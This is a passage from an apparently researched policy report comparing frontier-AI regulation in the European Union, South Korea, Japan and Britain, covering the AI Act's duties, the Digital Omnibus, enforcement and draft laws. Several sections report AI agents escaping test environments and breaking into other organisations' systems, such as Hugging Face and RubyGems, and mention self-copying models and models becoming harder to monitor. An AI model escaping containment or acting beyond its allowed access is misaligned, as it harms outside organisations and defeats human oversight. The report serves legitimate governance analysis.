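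Translation weakens any comparison across languages. The French version of the Paris statement, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), translates "people" as *population* in the title but as *peuples* in the opening paragraph, in the name of an earlier pact. The difficulty is greater with "safety" and "security", because many languages have one everyday word for both: *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish, *ānquán* in Chinese. A German or Spanish official may not have seen the change from "safety" to "security" as a change of subject. A Chinese official comparing translations of the Bletchley and New Delhi texts could find *ānquán* in both, although "safety" is missing from the English version of the New Delhi text.

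## European Union law on frontier models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, deals with catastrophic harm, and it was taking effect in stages while European leaders endorsed summit texts that left such harm out. Most of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as marking exams or scoring loan applicants, but one chapter places binding rules on the developers of general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties on those who make the most capable ones. In 2025 and 2026 the Union withdrew a related proposal and delayed much of the Act, but left that chapter almost alone.

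### Which models the rules cover

The Act's top category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most powerful capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". Foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights qualifies. The definition covers frontier risk, but it could also cover large-scale discrimination.

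Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes two ways a model can enter the category. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A *provider*, the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission when its model crosses the threshold. It may then challenge the presumption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk.

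All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers in the top category must also evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these additional duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

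These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, though, the Commission had no power to enforce them.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, details how developers can satisfy the four duties, including how much testing is enough. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the law. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers. The chapter on safety and security is for providers in the top category, and its ten commitments cover a model from planning to everyday use.

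The company first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will judge and control systemic risks, and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. It then identifies the risks, which must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The company also has to look for others.

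For each risk, the company gathers evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm might come about, and estimates its probability and severity. It must bring in independent outside evaluators unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or it cannot find anyone qualified.

The company next decides whether the risk is acceptable. It compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, mostly by what the model can do, and leaves a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. The tiers are the kind of capability thresholds that ministers in Seoul had wanted, but each company sets its own, so two developers could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

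The safeguard commitments cover the model's behaviour and its security. A developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, teach the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, or release it to a few customers first. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from outside thieves and the developer's own staff. The code also treats a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems as a security threat.

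Before release, the company sends the AI Office a model report that justifies its decision. The remaining commitments require it to assign internal responsibility for systemic risk, report serious incidents, keep records, and publish summaries where these would help reduce risk. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

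OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the code, Arab48 reports. Amazon and IBM also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers frontier risk, and rejected the rules on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, in August 2025.

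Meta must still comply with the law even though it refused to sign the code. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice, a signatory and the AI Office use a common checklist to discuss compliance, while a company outside the code has to persuade officials that its own method is good enough.

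### What the Union withdrew and delayed

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, since a work programme takes far longer than a day to prepare. The directive had never become law, so withdrawing it did not repeal any existing rule.

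It was still a loss for anyone harmed by a frontier model, because a victim would struggle to prove what had gone wrong inside an AI company. A separate directive on defective products, which covers software and applies from December 2026, fills only part of the gap, because individuals can claim under it but a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into cannot. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also notes that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough for an AI company, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

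The larger change came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and six days before the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which are uses of AI that could seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights. The duties for sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that other EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national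 authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

They also loosened some of the rules themselves. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding. They exempted machinery containing AI from most of the Act and left it to separate machinery law. Medium-sized firms gained some of the concessions that small firms already had, including lower maximum fines.

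Only one of these changes directly affected the code for frontier models. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by formal legal act, and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. Lawmakers considered formal approval unnecessary because such codes have limited legal effect. The change is small, since providers can still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate. The Omnibus did not amend the articles on the compute threshold, the four duties, the Commission's powers over models or the fines.

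### Powers and enforcement

Those powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Before August, companies chose how much access to new models to give the Commission. In May, a spokesperson quoted by KFGO said that OpenAI was offering access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

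By the time the powers began, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public (Foo, 2026).

The AI Office's first formal step was to request information. One set of requests covered security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The recipients included Chinese firms. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety,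 transparency measures*, so the date of 24 August given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is more likely.

A request for information is a mild measure, but it can lead to stronger ones. Companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models so that it does not have to rely on companies' own accounts.

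In September the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required about an incident in May. Soares reports that OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for distributing software packages. The duty to report applied in May, but the Commission could not issue fines until August, which may be one reason it announced no penalty.

Several outlets described the next stage as an investigation. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Union was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, after Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, spoke at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as saying there that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and sent requests about security, external evaluation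 and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so she was probably referring to them.

On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

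Virkkunen said in November that investigations were possible, which implies that none was yet open. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine under the frontier rules and no order to restrict a model.

### Models that escape from testing

The incidents also exposed a dispute about the law's scope. The Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. A company could therefore argue that the Act did not yet cover a model it was still testing, even one that had broken into another firm's servers.

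The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. The wording of the duty to assess risks, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, gives this some support because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. But a provider could reply that the duty concerns only models already on the market, and that "development" refers to where their risks originate.

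An unnamed Commission official took a narrower position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The Act would apply, however, if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This compromise is practical but fits poorly with the Commission's claim about the whole lifecycle. If the rules apply only after an escape, officials can punish a company for poor containment but may have no power to demand better containment beforehand. No court had ruled on the question by December 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers continue to contest the Act's reach.

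### Two companies before and after the Omnibus

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and releases it in the European Union in March 2026. That much compute is three times the Act's threshold, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The same amount is less than a third of the threshold in Biden's order, so the company would not have had to report the model to the US government even in 2024, when the order was in force.

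Orrin must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also prepare the documentation, copyright policy and training summary, and carry out the four additional duties. If it has signed the code, it must file its framework and model report as well. The Omnibus changed none of this, but in the summer of 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine Orrin. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it would be €60 million if Orrin's turnover were €2 billion and €15 million if its turnover were €200 million.

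Kestrel, another invented company, sells software that sorts CVs and ranks applicants. The EU's *AI Act* lists such software as high-risk. Kestrel will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, let the product log its activity, explain its limits to customers and allow for human oversight. Kestrel must also show that the software is accurate and secure, and assess whether it meets the rules before selling it.

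| | Orrin's model | Kestrel's CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Duties applied before the Omnibus | From release | From 2 August 2026 |
| Duties apply after the Omnibus | From release | From 2 December 2027 |
| Main enforcer | AI Office | National authority |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Kestrel gained more than the delay shown in the table. If it sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version to private employers without ever meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The original Act had a similar exemption for older systems, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to qualify and makes clear that one early sale covers later copies. Kestrel would still have to follow existing data protection and discrimination law, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects in 2028 may not have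 the Act's main safeguards.

### Whether this was a retreat

Those who see a retreat can point to the delay of the high-risk rules, which contain most of the Act's detailed obligations. The Union postponed them less than a week before the first were due to apply. Lawmakers wrote in the Omnibus that they wanted to "enhance competitiveness and innovation". They acted after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness and amid American trade pressure. Technical standards were late, but the Commission could have written common specifications instead.

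Enforcement on frontier models also looks slow next to the incidents. Hundreds of agents attacked a company in July, and by December the Commission had got no further than sending questions. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, wrote that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". According to Uuk's summary, an open letter to European leaders argues that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the Union needs the capacity to check them. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but does not specify an amount.

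One argument against calling the Omnibus a retreat is that lawmakers kept the Act's threshold, duties and fines for frontier models, although they were looking for burdens to remove and could have amended any part of the Act. They also set fixed new dates for high-risk systems instead of making the dates depend on when standards were ready, so companies "should not plan on the assumption of a further extension", according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

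EU lawmakers made the AI Act stricter in places. They banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Lawmakers also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the AI Office can inspect company offices and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

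The Union pulled back on AI regulation in general, probably for reasons that include competitiveness, but it did not repeal, delay or weaken the duties of frontier model developers. The case for a retreat is stronger on enforcement. Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers and needs "political backing, resources, and technical expertise". After four months of questions it is still unclear whether the office has them, because officials would normally gather evidence before imposing a fine. If the Commission left an unreported attack in Europe unpunished now that it can impose fines, that would be much stronger evidence of a retreat than anything in the Omnibus.

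## Japanese and South Korean AI laws

South Korea and Japan each passed a general AI law between December 2024 and May 2025. Like the European law, the Korean one contains binding duties for the most powerful models, though when it took effect the government believed no existing model was powerful enough to trigger them. The Japanese law contained no such duties, but in November 2026 the government outlined a revision that would add some, with penalties.

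### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills into one. Choi writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that both main parties supported it, in the same month that parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

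South Korean lawmakers had therefore passed the Act before the American retreat began. The following year is better evidence of whether South Korea followed the United States, because the science ministry still had to write the enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the Act's details, and could have used it to severely weaken the frontier duties. The ministry also had a reason to do so, since Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, wanted South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers.

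The Act had always served that aim as well. Article 1, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), combines the protection of human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness". The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials said the law was designed primarily to help the domestic industry grow. The law provides for research funding, data infrastructure, training and help for start-ups, and gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis. The News International's *South Korea passes world's first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation* reports that on the day the law took effect, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who used to run AI research at the electronics company LG, called it a "critical institutional foundation" for the top-three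 ambition.

Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law's duties into transparency rules, obligations for "high-impact" AI and safety requirements for frontier models. High-impact AI covers uses such as hiring, lending, medical devices and the water supply, much like the European Union's high-risk list. The frontier duties are in Article 32. A powerful system used in a hospital could fall under both the high-impact and frontier rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

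Article 32 requires companies with what the ministry calls high-performance AI to manage its risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and to report to the ministry on how they have done so. The decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training computation, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Biden's order, no longer in force by then, had used the same figure.

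### Fines and the grace period

In September 2025 the ministry presented the draft decree under the slogan "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Critics still thought it too burdensome. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticized compute thresholds as blunt and called for oversight based on how systems perform.

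Some commenters on the draft decree asked the ministry to suspend the obligations altogether. The ministry refused and kept the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Parliament also amended the Act that December (MLex, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*), before it took effect, to reorganise the presidential AI committee among other things. The frontier duties remained in place after both the consultation and the amendment.

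The Ministry of Science and ICT conceded on penalties, promising at least a year without fines. The Korea Herald reports that officials would not conduct fact-finding investigations during that time either. They would advise companies instead, and might extend the period if international standards or market conditions changed. EU lawmakers wrote their year without fines into the AI Act itself, whereas the Korean ministry added its own and can extend it.

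South Korea's penalties are small even after the grace period. The ministry can fine a company only if it ignores a corrective order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Under the European frontier rules, the maximum for a large company is at least €15 million, several hundred times as much.

South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies to foreign companies. A foreign company must appoint a local representative if it has global revenue of at least 1 trillion won, Korean sales of at least 10 billion won or a million daily users in Korea. OpenAI and Google met these criteria when the law took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The US Commerce Department, which had told its testing centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, advised American firms to assess their compliance before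 launching in Korea (International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*).

### What the Korean threshold catches

The Korean threshold is ten times the European one. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used from 2023 to 2025, does perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A company would need about 2,900 of them running for 100 days to reach the European threshold, and about 29,000 to reach the Korean one. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the larger run costs about $140 million, roughly 7,000 times the maximum Korean fine.

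Several of the strongest models of 2023 and 2024 fall between the two thresholds. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. OpenAI and Google published no figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, has estimated about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> respectively. The model made by Orrin, the invented company in the European example, also falls between the thresholds, so Orrin has all four European duties and none of the Korean duties under Article 32.

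A few models had passed both thresholds by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 each used several times 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Outside estimates put the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below both thresholds. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such figures, so outsiders cannot confidently say which thresholds the strongest models of 2026 pass.

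The estimates for Grok appear to conflict with the Korean government's position. Days before the Act took effect, officials said they believed no existing model, in South Korea or abroad, met the criteria. They may have doubted the estimates, which are rough. More likely, a model also has to meet other criteria, since The Korea Herald describes computation as one of the "indicators" the ministry uses. Officials presented South Korea as the first country to put a frontier duty of this kind into force, but by their account it covered no existing models when it began.

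### South Korea's response to frontier risk in 2026

Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Some would loosen it, for instance by exempting minor image edits from labelling. Others address frontier risk. An opposition member proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, arguing that the existing law dealt with such models inadequately. This would give South Korea something like the European Commission's power to designate models. A member of the governing party proposed that companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. She introduced that bill in June, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.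 Most of the bills were waiting in committee in early August.

The government was more cautious. On 6 November the presidential AI committee adopted principles for all future AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under these principles, ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and rules for companies should clarify existing standards rather than add duties. The committee had reason to want order, since members of parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years.

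Under an exception in the principles, the government will legislate quickly if AI misuse poses a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. An attack on critical infrastructure would presumably qualify, but because the exception is worded in terms of misuse, it does not obviously cover a model that does harm without anyone intending it.

The committee also created seven task forces. One is to prepare for superintelligence and propose ten additions to the national action plan by June 2027. The committee used "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not as Trump's new name for AI. Another task force, on cyber resilience, has until March 2027 to develop a system for checking AI security. The rest cover topics such as Korean-made chips, training data and cultural content.

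Ten days later, when the Act had been in force for ten months, lawyers at a forum in Seoul said companies still could not tell who had to fulfil which duties. According to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, they also complained that the law provides no adequate way to assign responsibility or compensate victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. That situation is close to the American incidents.

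### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan had relied on voluntary guidelines, and its government began to consider a law before Trump returned to office. In February 2025, an expert group recommended giving the guidelines and official inquiries a statutory basis. The cabinet approved a bill that month, parliament passed it on 28 May, and the whole law was in force by September. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) attributes the timing partly to disagreement abroad, with the European Union adopting detailed rules while the United States revoked its own. Japan's approach falls between the two, but much closer to the American one.

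Japan's Cabinet Office justified the country's AI law by saying that Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI and that much of the public was anxious about it. Only one of the law's 28 articles, Article 7, places responsibilities on companies. They should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with government policy. These responsibilities apply even to firms that only use AI at work, and the minister in charge told parliament that they also cover foreign firms doing business with people in Japan. The law has no fines, no compute threshold and no duty to test a model.

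The state's main tool is Article 16, under which officials collect information, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and then give companies guidance or advice. One Asia Lawyers notes that the government has considered naming companies in some cases, which would hurt a firm that cares about its reputation. But the article is written for violations that have already occurred, so it is poorly suited to a model that might help someone make a weapon.

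Lawmakers expected to return to the subject. A supplementary article requires the government to review the law as circumstances change. When parliamentary committees approved the bill, they asked the government to consider regulation proportionate to the risk if new dangers emerged that existing laws could not handle.

### The Hiroshima Process

Japan's main international contribution on advanced AI predates its AI law. As G7 chair in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles for everyone who works with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The code, published in October 2023, lists eleven actions for developers, including identifying and reducing risks before and after release, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated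 content. The risks it lists include chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. The code covers frontier risk about as well as the Bletchley Declaration, and it is addressed to companies.

To provide a check on their code, the G7 members asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to run a reporting scheme, which opened in February 2025. Companies that join answer a questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, secure their models, report on them publicly and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers.

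Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese, published the first reports in April 2025, and 24 had submitted reports by December 2025, according to One Asia Lawyers. That is slow growth for a scheme that is easy to join. The companies write the reports themselves, and nobody has the power to inspect their models to check the answers. Readers can usefully compare what two developers say about testing for cyberattack abilities, but they cannot tell from the reports whether the tests were any good.

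The scheme has had more influence inside Japan. The government's December 2025 guideline, which tells companies how to develop and use AI responsibly, draws on the code, and the Diet committees asked officials to let companies reuse their Hiroshima reports to meet any domestic reporting duty. Japan had no such duty in 2025, so this would have made little difference that year.

### Japan's draft rules of 2026

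Japan's position began to change after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyberattack abilities. In June 2026 the government published a draft of a new AI plan, six months after the first. The draft warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and said that the use of autonomous AI would be directly tied to economic, defence and technological strength (The Nation's *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks*). The cabinet approved the plan on 14 July. It expands the country's AI safety institute and aims to avoid depending too much on any one country or company, according to The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. The plan also commits the government to keep reviewing the AI law.

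A working group of seven experts began that review on 28 October, led by Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) is the most detailed account, published by 日本時事新聞, a small Japanese news site that summarises the Cabinet Office's papers. The group distinguished more capable AI from less capable AI, and severe risks from other risks. It concluded that only severe risks from highly capable AI needed new law, and that existing laws and guidelines could handle the rest. One member pointed out that existing laws mostly regulate uses of AI, so no rules covered the stage when companies develop and experiment with models.

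The group also had evidence that voluntary cooperation, on which the law relies, was failing after little more than a year. According to its outline of 18 November, the government had made inquiries under Article 16 and some companies, which the outline does not name, had not cooperated (日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026)).

A government panel presented the draft outline of Japan's revised AI law on 27 November. Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which carries a Jiji Press report. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), drawing on several other outlets, adds that providers would have to block answers that help with chemical, biological or nuclear threats. VOV's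 *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* reports that loss of control is another stated reason for the revision, and that providers would also have to report incidents in which a system malfunctions.

The government would enforce these duties in steps. If Orrin offered its chatbot in Japan and officials thought its safeguards were weak, they would first recommend a fix. If Orrin ignored the recommendation without good reason, they would issue an order. They could punish Orrin only if it disobeyed the order or refused to hand over a report they had requested. Weak safeguards alone would not be an offence. The drafters call these penalties "indirect", and explicitly rejected direct penalties for what companies do in research or in using AI.

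| | South Korea's Basic Act | Japan's Promotion Act | Japan's draft revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force since 2025 | Outline; bill planned for 2027 |
| Frontier models covered | From 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with other criteria | No separate category | High-performance services with enough users in Japan; threshold undecided |
| Main duty | Manage risks, protect users, report to the ministry | Cooperate with government policy | Take safety measures, report serious harm |
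| Trigger for a penalty | Ignoring a corrective order, once the grace period ends | None | Ignoring an order or a request for a report |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None | Undecided |

According to Infobae, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a possible maximum penalty of 100 million yen (about $627,000), some 30 times the Korean cap. The official text does not specify a figure, how soon companies would have to report incidents, whether officials could inspect their premises, or how to measure high performance. One option is to measure training computation, but a member of the working group warned that developers will need less of it over time and said the law should therefore also measure abilities.

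Companies lobbied more over the details of regulation than over the principle. The working group heard from six of them on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese branch said that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight only for frontier developers. It also wanted Hiroshima reports to count towards the new reporting duty, as the Diet committees had suggested in 2025. Google warned against rigid regulation and asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, which belongs to the Japanese technology group SoftBank, worried that rules without force abroad would burden only domestic firms. The outline would address this concern by covering foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan.

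Meanwhile, other parts of the government were working on lighter rules. A council that reports to the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, began discussing the removal of regulations that hinder AI and self-driving cars, with recommendations due around May 2027 (News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). On 24 November another panel, also under Shishido, began discussing who should pay when an AI agent makes a mistake, such as an unwanted purchase (*Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*). Akihisa Shiozaki, the deputy minister who opened the law review, told its first meeting that the problem was no longer a choice between more and less regulation.

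### Putting industry first

Judged by their stated aims alone, both governments put industry first. South Korea wrote competitiveness into Article 1 of its AI act and chose a threshold that, by its own account, no model met. Japan passed a promotion act, and its working group wrote in 2026 that the basic policy of encouraging AI and strengthening competitiveness did not need to change. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min) argues that the Korean act was designed to have weak enforcement.

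South Korea's parliament passed its AI law before Trump took office, and so before Washington withdrew from AI safety. The ministry could still have dropped or postponed Article 32 in 2025, when start-ups were complaining and it had an American precedent to cite. It kept the duties and postponed the fines. In *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, Mok (2026) suggests, as a criticism, that the country caught an "AI safety bug" from hosting the 2024 summit. He cites a survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups had no system for complying. If he is right about the summit, the motive came from the consensus of 2023 and 2024 and lasted after American support for that consensus ended.

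The South Korean government put industry first, which explains why the duties in its AI law are weak. But if it had cared only about growth, it would have had little reason to write a rule for models that its own companies were not yet building, or to defend that rule against industry.

Japan's draft is harder to reconcile with the view that these governments followed Washington. Japan's 2025 law resembled American policy in promoting AI, relying on cooperation and setting no penalties, but it continued a Japanese preference for voluntary rules that predated Trump's second term. In 2026 Japan moved towards binding duties while the White House still refused them. According to Jiji Press, the draft is apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Vance had warned governments in Paris against imposing such rules on American companies. The draft still draws partly on American models. For incident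 reports, it cites California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline in laws that New York and Illinois plan to bring in next year. Trump had told his attorney general to challenge state laws of this kind in court.

The draft is still an outline. The government intends to consult the public and submit a bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027, so Japan had no binding frontier rule at the end of 2026. Neither country was among the first signatories of the Call for Control in September 2026, but Takaichi told an international conference on AI security in November that Japan would revise its AI law.

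## Binding rules shelved in the UK, Canada and Australia

Britain, Canada and Australia, unlike Japan, had all announced plans for binding rules on advanced AI before Trump returned to office. None of the three had such rules in force by December 2026. Ministers set the plans aside at very different stages, and the strength of each as evidence of a retreat depends on how it failed.

No parliament in the three countries voted down a government bill on AI. Canada's bill lapsed because the session of parliament ended before members had finished with it, so its failure does not show that a majority opposed it. Britain's government never introduced a bill, and Australia's got no further than a consultation paper. A bill that was never introduced has no text, so outsiders can only guess what it would have required. In California, by contrast, both houses passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024,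 and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

### Britain: a bill never introduced

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Hansen, a critic on the left, quotes this passage in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* and describes it as a pledge of a comprehensive AI bill, but the pledge covered only a few companies. Labour won the election on 4 July. In the King's Speech on 17 July, which lists a British government's plans for the coming session, the new government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models but did not name a bill.

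That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The law would have been modest by European standards, mostly obliging companies to do what they had already promised.

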